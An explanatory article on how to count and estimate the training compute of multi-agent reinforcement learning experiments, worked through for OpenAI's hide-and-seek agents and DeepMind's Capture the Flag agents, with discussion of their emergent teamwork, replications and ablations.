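# Compute budgets of multi-agent reinforcement learning experiments that produced cooperative or social behavior

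## How a multi-agent training budget is counted

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, usually a game. Each agent has a policy, a rule (in practice a neural network) that turns what the agent observes into a choice of action. After every action, the environment moves to a new state and each agent receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. An episode is one complete play of the game, from start to reset. Because all the agents learn at once, each faces an environment that keeps changing for reasons it cannot observe. In *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) present self-play, in which an agent trains with copies or past versions of itself, as a partial remedy that makes learning more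 stable.

Researchers have seen teamwork, division of labor and restraint in multi-agent training. The best-known examples come from hide-and-seek, Capture the Flag, the StarCraft II system AlphaStar, the Dota 2 system OpenAI Five and Melting Pot, a suite of social test games. It is hard to work out how much compute each result took, mostly because papers use the same words for different quantities.

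### Who gets the reward

"Cooperation" means different things under different reward schemes. With a team reward, every member receives the same amount, so an agent that helps a teammate score gains as much as the scorer, and there is no conflict of interest within the team. Teamwork under this scheme shows that the agents learned to coordinate, which can be difficult, but it isn't evidence that any of them would give something up for another.

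In a social dilemma, each agent has its own reward, and the selfish choice gives each one a higher reward but leaves all of them worse off if they all make it. The textbook case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, two prisoners each choose to confess or to lie. If both lie, they serve 2 years each, and if both confess, 7 years each. If only one confesses, the confessor serves 1 year and the liar 8. Whatever the other does, confessing saves a prisoner one year (1 instead of 2, or 7 instead of 8), so two prisoners who reason this way serve 7 years each when they could have served 2. Mutual confession is a Nash equilibrium because neither prisoner can do better by changing only his own choice. An agent cooperates here by passing up a gain it could have taken.

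In a zero-sum game, the players' gains and losses cancel out in every outcome, so two players have no reason to cooperate. Many competitive team games are zero-sum between teams, but teammates share a reward. Agents in these games help their teammates because doing so helps the team win.

### Steps, frames and FLOP

An environment step is one tick of the simulated world, however many agents are in it. An agent step is one observation and one action by one agent. If four players all act at every tick, each environment step contains four agent steps.

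The software used for an experiment does not show whether a paper counts environment steps or agent steps. RLlib, the reinforcement learning library maintained by the Ray project, lets users measure batch size in either unit, so two groups can set the same batch size and one can collect four times as much data as the other. The ratio of agent steps to environment steps also isn't always the number of players. RLlib's environment steps are guaranteed only to contain at least one agent step each, and the average falls below the number of players in games where players take turns or drop out.

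Suppose a paper reports "one billion steps" for a four-player game, and each agent runs a network of one million parameters (the weights set by training). Suppose also that one agent step takes 8 million FLOP, a figure derived below. If these are environment steps, the run had 4 billion agent steps and used 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If they are agent steps, it used 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Both totals look reasonable, so a reader can't tell from them which kind of step was meant.

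The word "frame" is also ambiguous. Some papers use it to mean an environment step, but a game engine may draw several frames for each decision the agents make. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which the engine runs at 30 frames a second and the policy acts on every fourth frame. The abstract gives the batch size as about 2 million frames, while the main text gives 1 to 3 million timesteps, apparently for the same quantity. Dividing the abstract's figure by four to get timesteps would therefore probably be wrong.

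A FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning one addition or one multiplication. Training budgets are totals of these, whereas chip specifications give a rate, FLOP per second. Neural networks mostly perform multiply-adds, which multiply two numbers and add the product to a running sum. Some papers and measuring tools count a multiply-add as one operation. *Estimation*, the current documentation from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI training runs, counts it as two, as manufacturers do when they rate their chips. Confusing the two conventions halves or doubles a total.

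Larger budgets are often reported in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for 86,400 seconds, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Many sources round this to 10²⁰, which overstates a converted total by 16%, a small error compared with the others in this field.

### Counting the operations

A fully connected layer multiplies each weight by one input value and adds the product to a sum. This multiply-add counts as two FLOP, so a network with P parameters needs about 2P FLOP for a forward pass, the calculation an agent uses to pick an action.

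Training also requires a backward pass. For each layer, the training program calculates how the error depends on the layer's weights, to correct them, and how it depends on the layer's inputs, to carry the correction to the layer below. Each calculation takes about as much compute as the forward pass, so Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts the backward pass as twice the forward one. Two FLOP forward and four backward give the factor of 6 per parameter for every example the network learns from. Updating the weights adds little compute per example when the batch is large, because the program updates them only once per batch.

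For reinforcement learning the two costs add up as follows:

**compute ≈ agent steps × parameters × (6 × sample reuse + 2)**

The 2 is for acting and the 6 is for learning. Sample reuse is the number of times each recorded agent step goes into a learning update. Berner and colleagues measure it as the rate at which the learner consumes data divided by the rate at which the games produce it. With a sample reuse of 1, an agent step takes 8 FLOP per parameter, which gives the 8 million in the four-player example. With a sample reuse of 3, it takes 20 FLOP per parameter.

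*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) applies the same two-term sum to language models and counts the data a model generates separately from the data it learns from. Self-play often needs separate counts too, because a frozen older copy that serves only as an opponent still uses 2 FLOP per parameter per step to act but is not trained. In a two-player game against such opponents, each step the learner takes requires 10 FLOP per parameter, including the opponent's moves.

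Some algorithms reuse data much more heavily, storing past steps in a large memory and drawing a whole batch from it after every new action. If each new step triggers an update on 256 stored steps, learning takes 1,536 FLOP per parameter, compared with 2 for acting. For this reason, *RLx2* (2022) leaves acting out of its compute count.

The formula also assumes a single network. Many methods train a second one, a critic, which estimates future reward. *Neural Thickets* (2026) counts 8 FLOP per parameter per token (a word or word fragment) for a language-model method with a policy and a frozen reference copy, and 14 when a full-sized critic is added. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts generating the text and learning from it as separate passes for the method without a critic, which comes to 10 by the same arithmetic. When the critic and policy share most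 of their layers, as they often do in game-playing agents, the critic adds little compute.

### Where the parameter rule breaks

The parameter count is a proxy for the number of connections, which determines the amount of computation. A forward pass takes about two floating-point operations per connection, as Epoch AI points out. In a fully connected layer, each weight is used for one connection, so either count works.

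The 2P rule, which counts two operations per weight for each forward pass, can greatly underestimate the cost of a network with convolutional layers, the usual first stage of a network that sees images. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the picture and uses the same weights at every position. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis that set out the counting method, works through the layers of DQN, an early agent that learned Atari games from the screen. DQN's first layer has only 3,072 weights (16 filters of 8 × 8 pixels in 3 channels), but it applies them at 400 positions, for 1.23 million multiply-adds. The whole network has about 675,000 weights and performs 2.55 million multiply-adds per forward pass, so the 2P rule would underestimate its cost by a factor of nearly four.

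The convolution formula in Epoch AI's current documentation multiplies the squares of the image's height and width and omits the filter size. For DQN's first layer, it gives about 300 million FLOP, while a direct count gives 2.5 million. Testing a reference table's formula on a case like this can catch such errors. The table in the older guide has the right form: 2 × filter area × input channels × number of filters × image area ÷ stride², where the stride is the distance the filter moves between positions.

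Recurrent layers, which carry a memory from one moment to the next, cause trouble of another sort. The most common type, the LSTM, obeys the 2P rule at each time step, since it uses each weight once. But it uses all of them again at the next time step, and training programs often bundle many steps into one "sample". Berner and colleagues, for example, train on samples of 16 timesteps. A reader who multiplies the number of samples by 6P gets a sixteenth of the true figure. Counting in agent steps avoids the problem. (The older Epoch AI guide still has a factor of 3.5 in its appendix on recurrent models, where its main text has settled on 3 times the forward pass. The difference is about 17%.)

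The compute count needs no correction when agents share one set of weights, provided P is the size of the network that a single agent runs. Four players that share a million-parameter network have only one million parameters in total, but they still perform four forward passes at every tick.

### Counting hardware time

When a paper does not describe its network in enough detail, the other route goes through the machines:

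**compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization**

Utilization is the share of the chips' advertised peak speed that a run reaches. For example, 100 chips with a peak of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each have a combined peak of 10 petaflop/s. Ten days at 30% utilization would therefore use 10 × 10 × 0.3 = 30 petaflop/s-days, or 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Papers seldom report utilization. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large distributed runs, and OpenAI in 2018 assumed 33% for GPUs and 17% for CPUs. Epoch AI's range comes mainly from language models, whose training data is already on disk. In reinforcement learning, a running game generates the data, and chips sit idle while they wait for it, so utilization may well be lower.

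Peak speed is uncertain too, because a chip runs faster when it works with numbers stored in fewer bits. The GPUs in papers from 2018 had an average peak speed of 9.4 × 10¹² FLOP per second with 32-bit numbers and 1.1 × 10¹⁴ with 16-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI. Guessing the wrong number format for a paper from that year could therefore throw the estimate off by a factor of almost twelve.

For these reasons Epoch AI prefers to count operations when the details allow. The two methods tend to agree where someone has tried both. For the image classifier AlexNet, OpenAI got 0.0054 petaflop/s-days by counting operations and 0.0058 from hardware time. For a large automated search over network designs, it got 22 by counting and 31 from hardware time. Epoch AI compared the methods on a few models and found that their estimates differed by at most a factor of 1.7. These comparisons are less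 reassuring for games, because DQN, the only game-playing agent among OpenAI's worked examples, has only an operation count.

The reliability of a compute total depends on whether the experimenters reported it, a third party estimated it, or it was calculated from published step counts and network sizes. Epoch AI's database labels an entry "confident" if its 90% interval is within a factor of 3, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of 31. Figures reported directly by the developers count as confident, as do estimates whose only real assumption is a hardware utilization between 30% and 50%. Estimates that rely on guesses about the hardware and the training time are speculative.

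### What published totals leave out

Even an accurate total may cover only part of the run. Berner and colleagues, who are unusually open about this, published a figure that covers only optimization, the learning updates on GPUs, which took roughly 30% of the money. Another 30% went to GPUs that ran the policy to choose actions, 30% to CPUs that ran the game, and 10% to overhead such as control machines and evaluation. The whole run therefore cost more than three times as much as optimization alone.

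The gap is much smaller in FLOP. At a sample reuse of about 1, which their system aimed for, acting adds only a third to the arithmetic of learning by the formula (2 on top of 6). Yet acting occupied about as many GPUs as learning did, so the acting GPUs must have been far less busy with useful arithmetic, perhaps a third as busy if the chips were alike. Running the game on CPUs adds nothing to a count of neural-network operations, even if it makes up a large share of the cost.

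The same omission appears in recent language-model work. *Planner-R1* (2025) reports a training total that excludes generating responses and running the reference model, though it notes that generation and updating typically take similar amounts of compute, within the same order of magnitude.

An experiment usually involves more training runs than its paper reports. Researchers search for good hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that training does not adjust by itself), abandon runs that fail, and repeat experiments with different random seeds to check that a result was not luck. Epoch AI recommends leaving the trial versions out of the count, partly because papers seldom disclose them and partly because reproducing the system requires only the final recipe. That rule is sensible for comparing systems, but it can leave out most of the compute used. For example, a group that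 tries 20 settings for a tenth of the full training length each, and then trains five seeds to the end, uses the compute of seven full runs, though its paper may well report the compute of only one.

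## Self-play in hide-and-seek

In 2019 researchers at OpenAI trained small teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. Over hundreds of millions of games, the agents learned to build shelters, to break into them with ramps, and to keep the ramps out of their opponents' reach. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) reports six successive strategies, although the reward depended almost entirely on who could see whom. The paper gives episode counts, a training time, the network size and the learning algorithm's settings, but not the hardware or total compute. A FLOP figure therefore has to be calculated from those details.

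### The game

Each game has one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a physics simulation with three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. An episode lasts 240 environment steps. For the first 40% of them, the seekers cannot move and no agent receives a reward, which gives the hiders time to prepare. At every step after that, each hider receives +1 if no seeker can see any hider and −1 otherwise, and each seeker receives the opposite. The only other incentive is a penalty of 10 for straying too far outside the play area, so agents earn nothing for touching a box.

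An agent can move, grab the nearest object in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it, so the other team can't move it. Agents receive the positions and velocities of whatever lies in front of them and in line of sight, along with 30 distance readings, rather than images. This keeps the network small, at 1.6 million parameters.

Hiders and seekers all use the same weights, but each agent has its own observations and memory. They train by self-play, so their opponents improve at the same pace as they do. The learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits how far any one update can change the policy. This lets it learn from the same recorded games several times before they go out of date, and these repeated passes account for most of the arithmetic.

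### Six stages

The agents first learn crude running and chasing. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders start building forts during the preparation phase by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. After another 75 million episodes, the seekers learn to drag a ramp to the fort and jump in. After only about 10 million more, the hiders learn to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building.

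Baker and colleagues expected the progression to end there. At about 380 million episodes, however, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and "surf" it to the fort. This works because agents in the simulation can push themselves along without touching the ground, and a box they are gripping moves with them. The hiders responded by locking every box before building.

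Each team's new strategy gives the other team a new problem to solve, so nobody has to design a series of increasingly hard tasks. The researchers call the resulting sequence of problems an autocurriculum.

| Stage | Episodes so far (reported) | Environment steps (worked out) | Training FLOP (worked out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort building | about 25 million | 6 billion | 0.3–1.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Ramp use | about 100 million | 24 billion | 1.1–4.5 × 10¹⁹ |
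| Ramp defense | about 110 million, or 132.3 million | 26 or 32 billion | 1.2–5.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Box surfing | about 380 million | 91 billion | 0.4–1.7 × 10²⁰ |

The paper gives two figures for the training needed to reach ramp defense. Its account of the stages adds up to 110 million episodes, but a later passage on scale gives 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion frames, and 34 hours for the default model. The paper doesn't explain the difference of about 20%, which is small next to the other uncertainties. The second figure is more useful because it shows what a "frame" is. At 240 steps each, 132.3 million episodes come to 31.75 billion steps, so a frame here is an environment step.

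### Teamwork among the hiders

Because the hiders shared a team reward, they only had to learn to coordinate, and there is decent evidence that they did. Hiders building a shelter often fetched one box each. In the simpler "quadrant" environment, which had a single room in one corner, one hider brought the ramp inside while the other dragged a box out of a corner and passed it to its teammate.

The best measurement of cooperation comes from the last stage, where the hiders try to lock all the boxes before the seekers can move. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that larger teams divide the labor. The gain is modest, since each hider locked on average about 63% as many boxes as a lone hider in teams of two, and about 45% as many in teams of three. Some teams may have run out of boxes, although they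 note that lone hiders and teams of two often ran out of time first.

In an appendix experiment, the researchers trained one hider against one seeker, with everything else still random, and all six stages appeared. Forts, ramps and surfing therefore came from competition between the sides and did not require teammates. Team size mattered in a version without walls, where teams of one to three reached four stages and lone players reached two.

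### Estimating the FLOP

If the number of hiders and the number of seekers are each equally likely to be one, two or three, a game has four agents on average. The 31.7 billion frames needed to reach ramp defense then contain about 127 billion agent steps. Training on each step once, at 6 FLOP for each of 1.6 million parameters, takes 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The learner went over the data many more times than that. The appendix describes the procedure:

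1. Machines play the games and cut the recordings into chunks of 10 consecutive steps.
2. The learner collects 320,000 chunks in a buffer.
3. One "optimization step" consists of 60 small updates, each on a minibatch of 64,000 chunks.
4. A chunk can stay in use for at most 4 optimization steps.

Sixty minibatches of 64,000 make 3.84 million chunks, 12 times the size of the buffer, so each optimization step uses every chunk 12 times on average. The sample reuse is 12 if new games replace the whole buffer after every step, and 48 if every chunk stays for the full four steps. The run to ramp defense therefore comes to between 1.5 × 10¹⁹ and 5.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 0.2 to 0.7 petaflop/s-days, including 2 FLOP per parameter for acting, which makes up at most 3% of the total.

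Box surfing took 380 million episodes, 2.9 times as many. By the same arithmetic, that is 4.3 × 10¹⁹ to 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and about four days of training if the speed stayed constant. Baker and colleagues plotted the progression as an average of three independent runs, so the main result alone took about three times this much compute.

PPO trains a critic alongside the policy, and in this experiment the critic is a separate network. The paper doesn't state whether the 1.6 million parameters include the critic, but the layer sizes suggest that they do. Each network has an LSTM with 256 units, which has about 524,000 weights if it also takes 256 inputs, and the remaining layers are small. Two such networks have roughly 1.6 million parameters in total, and one would have far fewer.

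The other question is how to count shared weights, and accounting for their reuse raises the estimate. The network uses the same weights once for every object in view. Its attention block, which relates the objects to one another, probably has about 65,000 weights (four 128 × 128 matrices). An average game has four agents, six boxes and two ramps, so each of these weights is used in 12 multiply-adds per step instead of one. Over both networks, this adds about 1.4 million multiply-adds to the 1.6 million given by the parameter rule, so the true totals could be nearly double those in the table.

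The 34-hour training time gives a loose check on the compute estimate for ramp defense. Using that much compute in 34 hours would require a sustained speed of 1.2 to 4.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or about 40 to 155 GPUs of the kind typical in 2018 papers, running 32-bit arithmetic at a third of their peak speed. Those GPU counts are plausible because OpenAI trained the agents on the infrastructure it had built for OpenAI Five, but they don't narrow the range of the estimate.

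These totals exclude the versions of the game that the researchers discarded. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behavior, describes an early hide-and-seek playground without boundaries, where agents ran away forever. The researchers had to fix the environment and train again each time the agents found a loophole like this, and nobody has published how much compute those rounds used.

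### What stopped the progression

Baker and colleagues also changed one part of the training at a time and recorded how far the agents got. With minibatches of 32,000 chunks or more, the agents reached ramp defense (stage 4) after roughly the same number of episodes, and larger batches mainly shortened training time. With minibatches of 16,000 or 8,000, they did not reach it. Baker and colleagues describe these small-batch runs as never converging, but OpenAI's web article on the experiment reports only that they did not reach stage 4 in the allotted number of episodes, so a longer run might have succeeded.

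In the default setup, the critic receives the full state of the game, including objects and opponents hidden from the agent it is judging. This is allowed because the critic is used only during training. When the researchers restricted the critic to what the agent itself could see, the agents learned to use ramps but did not learn to defend against them within the same compute budget. A likely reason is that, without information about hidden seekers, the critic cannot distinguish a fort that works because it is well built from one that works by luck, so its estimates of future reward are noisier.

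Less variety in the games also meant fewer stages. Removing the interior and exterior walls cut the number of stages from six to four. Removing the walls and leaving only one agent on each side cut it to two, and the hiders just ran, using boxes as movable shields. Fixing the number and shapes of the boxes did no harm as long as the walls stayed random. A wider range of situations makes learning easier because only a very specific series of actions produces a working fort, and an agent that acts almost at random has to build one by accident before it can learn from it. A wall that already closes off two sides of a space makes that accident far more likely.

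Some design choices changed the amount of training needed but not the outcome. Agents with separate networks still reached all six stages but needed more episodes. The number of episodes could also increase drastically if only the agent that locked an object, rather than anyone on its team, could unlock it, or if the minimum number of long boxes changed. Compared with a simpler design of about the same size, the attention block reduced the number of episodes, but training took slightly longer in wall-clock time because attention needs more arithmetic per step. A lower step count therefore doesn't necessarily mean less compute.

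### Adding food

The researchers also tried games with a second objective. In one, hiders could earn extra reward by eating food near the center of the play area, but only while the whole team was hidden. They learned to build their forts around the food.

In a harder version, each piece of food vanished when eaten and reappeared elsewhere in a central square, so a useful fort had to enclose the whole square. When the square's sides were a sixth as long as those of the play area, three hiders learned to build such a fort after 1.5 × 10¹⁰ samples. When they were a fifth as long, the hiders needed about 4.5 × 10¹⁰ samples, three times as many. When they were a quarter as long, the hiders did not learn to enclose the square during the training that was run, and instead ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

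The most elaborate teamwork in the paper appeared in a game without hiding, in which three hiders had to keep two seekers away from 50 pellets of food. After about 7 × 10¹⁰ samples, the hiders had learned to trap the seekers in a corner, a better strategy than the large fort around the pellets that the researchers had expected. Two hiders pushed the seekers into the corner during the preparation phase, while the seekers could not move. The third followed at a distance, then quickly brought a box to wall them in without blocking its teammates' way out. The number of samples needed depended heavily on a penalty for hiders who came close to the outer walls, which in the basic version applied only after the preparation phase. The trap appeared after 3.5 × 10¹⁰ samples without the penalty and after 1.4 × 10¹¹ when it applied throughout the episode.

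Baker and colleagues don't define a "sample", so the ambiguity about steps applies here too. By the same arithmetic as before, the 7 × 10¹⁰ samples come to 0.8–3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP if each is an agent step, and five times as much if each is an environment step with five agents.

### Transfer to other tasks

To test whether agents trained to move boxes with 10¹⁹ FLOP or more would learn other box-moving tasks quickly, the researchers trained hide-and-seek agents further on five new single-agent tasks and compared them with two baselines. One baseline started from random weights, and the other had first trained alone with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states.

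The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both baselines (agents trained from scratch and agents rewarded for exploring) on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking several boxes in an order they had to discover, and placing boxes on marked sites. On a fourth task, counting objects that had moved out of sight, they did slightly worse than the agents rewarded for exploring. The fifth task was to build a shelter around a cylinder, which is close to what hiders do in every game. The hide-and-seek agents learned this slightly more slowly than the agents trained from scratch and reached the same final performance.

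Additional training improved only some abilities. On the lock-and-return task, agents from the sixth stage scored 20% higher than agents from the first. On the construction tasks, the stage made little difference, and agents that had never learned to use a tool did about as well as the others. The later stages improved the agents' play at hide-and-seek but added little general ability to build things. Baker and colleagues suggest that the skills are "entangled", meaning that the network stores them in a form that further training cannot easily separate and reuse. The agents did cope with small changes to the game. Their reward fell only gradually when they faced four to six hiders or more than two ramps, neither of which they had met in training.

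### Replications and remakes

The closest replication is in *SRL* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a system for large-scale reinforcement learning and tested it on hide-and-seek with the original environment, network and PPO settings. Yi Wu worked on both this paper and the OpenAI experiment, so the replication isn't fully independent. It reproduced the first four stages, up to ramp defense. The system reached ramp defense up to 3 times faster than OpenAI had reported when the policy ran on CPUs during play, and up to 5 times faster with GPUs, partly because it needed fewer games. *SRL* could compare only with the published times, because OpenAI had never revealed how much hardware it used.

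The smallest setup that Mei and colleagues list used four A100 GPUs for learning, with a batch of 320,000 steps, or 32,000 chunks. OpenAI's default batch was twice that size and would have required eight A100s. An A100 has a peak speed of 1.95 × 10¹³ FLOP per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. If such a run took between a fifth and a third of OpenAI's 34 hours, eight A100s could have done at most 4 to 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, well under the low estimate for ramp defense. In the A100's faster, less precise mode for 32-bit data, the limit is eight times higher, and at 30% utilization the total would be 0.9 to 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is close to the estimate for 12 passes over the data and far from the one for 48. The check is rough, since the speedups behind the assumed run time are maxima and may belong to a different batch size, but it supports the low end of the range.

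Another experiment used a playground twice the size, where agents had to search further for boxes in the same preparation time. On the same hardware, ramp defense took almost twice as long to appear. Doubling the hardware to more than 15,000 CPU cores and 32 A100s halved that time, but only in the version that ran the policy on CPUs.

Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, built a small remake with flying agents and report that hiders learned to build shelters in 2.3 million steps. OpenAI's hiders took 25 million episodes, or 6 billion steps, which the paper mistakenly gives as 25 million steps. The remake therefore took about 2,600 times fewer steps, probably mostly because its problem was easier. Kamal and colleagues rewarded hiders for closing doors and windows and trained them on four levels of increasing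 difficulty, and the 2.3 million steps fall within the easiest level. In a comparison run of 3.3 million steps without the graded levels, hiders learned only to run away.

Other researchers have trained single stages. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) uses the quadrant version with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (2021) reduces ramp use to a single-agent task in which a seeker must get over the wall of a room where a hider sits still. After 25 million steps, the best method succeeded 99.7% of the time and the worst 6.4%. In the original experiment, ramp use appeared after about 24 billion steps, roughly a thousand times as many. The tasks differ greatly, but the gap suggests that agents can learn to use a ramp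 in fairly few steps once someone has set it as the task. In self-play, the agents first had to create a situation in which a ramp was useful.

*AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from MirroS, describes the most recent remake, which has one hider and one seeker. It uses pretrained foundation models, which start with knowledge of objects such as ramps. The models see rendered images, act by writing short programs, and keep written notes from one round of five games to the next. Hiders built a shelter by round 4 (at most 20 games), and seekers used a ramp by round 10 (at most 50 games). The abstract presents this as a substantial gain in learning efficiency over conventional reinforcement learning, which takes millions of episodes. The body of the report, however, warns against reading the two sets of numbers as a ratio of sample efficiency, because OpenAI's agents began with random weights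 and had to learn even how objects move. A fair comparison of compute would also have to include the compute used to pretrain the model, which the count of games omits.

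## Population-based training in Capture the Flag

DeepMind trained 30 separate agents together on the video game Capture the Flag, a year before the hide-and-seek experiment, in which one set of weights controlled every player. The training program periodically replaced a weak agent with an altered copy of a stronger one, a method known as population-based training. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018; published in *Science* in 2019) describes the resulting "For The Win" (FTW) agents.

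### The game

Two teams of two play for five minutes in a modified version of Quake III Arena, a first-person shooter. A player scores by taking the flag from the opponents' base and carrying it home, but the capture counts only while the team's own flag is in its base. A team therefore has to attack and defend at once. Tagging an opponent sends that player back to their own base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying. The map changes from game to game, so agents can't memorize a route.

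Each agent sees a color image of 84 × 84 pixels from its own viewpoint. Fifteen times a second, it picks one of 540 combinations of moving, turning, jumping and tagging. Teammates cannot send each other messages and learn about each other only from what they see.

### Two loops

Each game gives an agent only one win or loss, after 4,500 decisions, which is too little feedback for it to work out which decisions mattered. In the inner loop, each agent therefore learns from its own internal reward, a table of values for 13 events such as "I picked up the flag" or "my teammate captured the flag". Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's network to collect more of this reward.

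The outer loop adjusts the table itself, along with settings such as the learning rate:

1. The training program keeps a skill rating for every agent, based on the results of its games.
2. At intervals, it compares an agent with another one chosen at random and estimates how often two copies of one would beat two copies of the other.
3. If the gap is large enough, the weaker agent takes over the stronger one's weights, internal rewards and settings.
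4. Each copied reward or setting then has a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%.
5. The agent plays 1,000 games before it can change again.

According to the preprint, copying occurs when an agent's estimated win probability is below 70%. Taken literally, this would trigger copying even between nearly equal agents, so the intended rule is probably that copying occurs only when the stronger agent is expected to win at least 70% of the time.

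The outer loop imitates natural selection on a small scale and is the only part of training where winning counts directly. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) write in *Capture the Flag*, DeepMind's web article on the work, that the agents learn from a single signal per match, whether their team won. That describes the outer loop, but the inner loop learns from game events.

The researchers also chose the sign of each reward. At the start, every agent had a positive reward for a teammate's captures and a negative reward for the opponents' captures, with the sizes drawn at random. The outer loop could adjust only these sizes, because a 20% change can't turn a positive number negative, so agents gained from a teammate's success throughout training.

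### Four years of play per agent

Jaderberg and colleagues report two billion steps of training, or about 450,000 games. The two figures agree, since 450,000 games of 4,500 steps make 2.03 billion. At 15 steps a second, two billion steps are 4.2 years of continuous play.

The figure of 450,000 games is best read as the experience of one agent. The preprint counts games this way when it describes what the FTW agent had learned after 45,000 or 200,000 games. On this reading, the population of 30 accumulated 6 × 10¹⁰ agent steps, or about 127 years of play. Because four agents take part in each game, this required about 3.4 million games. If 450,000 were the total for the whole experiment, each agent would have played only 60,000 games.

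The games ran in 1,920 parallel processes. At normal playing speed, 3.4 million five-minute games would have taken these processes about six days. That is a plausible length for a training run, but the preprint does not report how long training took.

Each of the four players in a game sends its experience to its own learner, so no compute is spent on opponents that don't learn. Training a population therefore takes no more compute per agent step than self-play. The total is 30 times larger because 30 networks each need two billion steps. Part of that compute would have been spent searching for good settings anyway, and here the search happens within the reported run instead of in uncounted trial runs.

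### Estimating the FLOP

The preprint gives no compute total and does not name the training hardware, so a FLOP estimate depends on an assumption about the network. DQN, the Atari agent whose layers OpenAI counted, takes images of the same size and needs about 5 million FLOP per forward pass. The FTW network adds two LSTMs, an external memory and several outputs used only to improve training. This estimate assumes it needs four times as much as DQN, or 20 million FLOP per forward pass.

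The learner trains on the most recent games and uses each step about once, so each agent step takes as much compute as four forward passes, or 80 million FLOP. The total for 6 × 10¹⁰ agent steps is 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 0.06 petaflop/s-days. One training task also replays old images, but it adds only 96 to each batch of 3,200 steps.

The factor of four is a guess, so this total is "speculative" on Epoch AI's scale. The total also leaves out the compute used by the game engine, which had to render a separate view for every player.

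Taken at face value, the estimate puts the whole population's compute at about a tenth of the lowest estimate for box surfing in hide-and-seek. The hide-and-seek agents took about six times as many agent steps, and repeated passes over their data increased the compute per step, even though those agents did not process images.

### From following to defending

The researchers cut recorded games into two-second pieces and used an algorithm to sort them into 32 groups of similar behavior. Early in training, agents learned to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Midway through, they often followed their teammate, but they had mostly stopped by the end. Late in training, they defended their home base more often, while the outer loop doubled the penalty for a capture by the opponents.

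In the 2019 article, Jaderberg and colleagues explain that agents followed their teammates less often as they learned to cooperate in a more complementary way. The explanation makes sense because two players who move together can't attack and defend at the same time, but the frequencies alone don't prove it, since many other skills were improving during the same games.

The agents also kept track of their teammates. Without being trained to represent this, one agent's network developed a neuron that was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag.

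The agents passed average human players after roughly 100,000 games each and strong players after roughly 180,000. By the same arithmetic, those points correspond to about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ and 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the population. More than half of the budget therefore went to improvement beyond strong human play, and base defense returned during this stage.

### Playing with people

DeepMind invited 40 people with experience of first-person games to several tournaments. The participants played in randomly mixed teams of humans and agents, did not know which players were agents, and could not talk to each other. On average, a team of two humans captured 16 fewer flags per game than a team of two FTW agents. No pair of humans beat a pair of agents, but teams of one human and one agent did so about 5% of the time.

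In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players. This is some evidence that the agents could work with unfamiliar teammates, since they had trained only with one another. But a partner may well seem collaborative just because it wins games, and the web article gives no scores that would separate collaboration from winning.

Two professional games testers, who could talk to each other freely, tried to find weaknesses in a fixed pair of agents. On a single complex map, the testers won consistently after six hours of practice by mapping the agents' usual routes and avoiding those routes. When the map changed every game, they won 25% of games and drew 6.3% after twelve hours of practice. The agents' networks did not change after training, so the agents could not adapt to opponents who had studied their habits.

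Some of the agents' strength came from speed and aim. They responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for humans, and landed 80% of their tags, compared with 48%. The researchers later trained agents with a 267-millisecond delay in what they saw. Strong human players won only 21% of their games against these agents, and the testers won 30%, so fast reactions explain only part of the result.

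### What the population added

Jaderberg and colleagues trained simpler versions of the agent to find out which parts mattered. An agent trained by self-play with only a win-or-lose reward stayed near the level of random play. A self-play agent rewarded with the game's standard points (such as 6 for a capture and 5 for a teammate's capture) improved but leveled off below strong human players.

A separate test measured how well two copies of an agent worked together on unfamiliar maps with no opponents. The score was the average number of flags the pair captured per match.

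| Agent | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play, standard points | 9 |
| Population, standard points | 14 |
| Population, evolved rewards | 23 |
| Full FTW agent, which adds the two-speed memory | 37 |
| Scripted bots supplied with the game | 14 |

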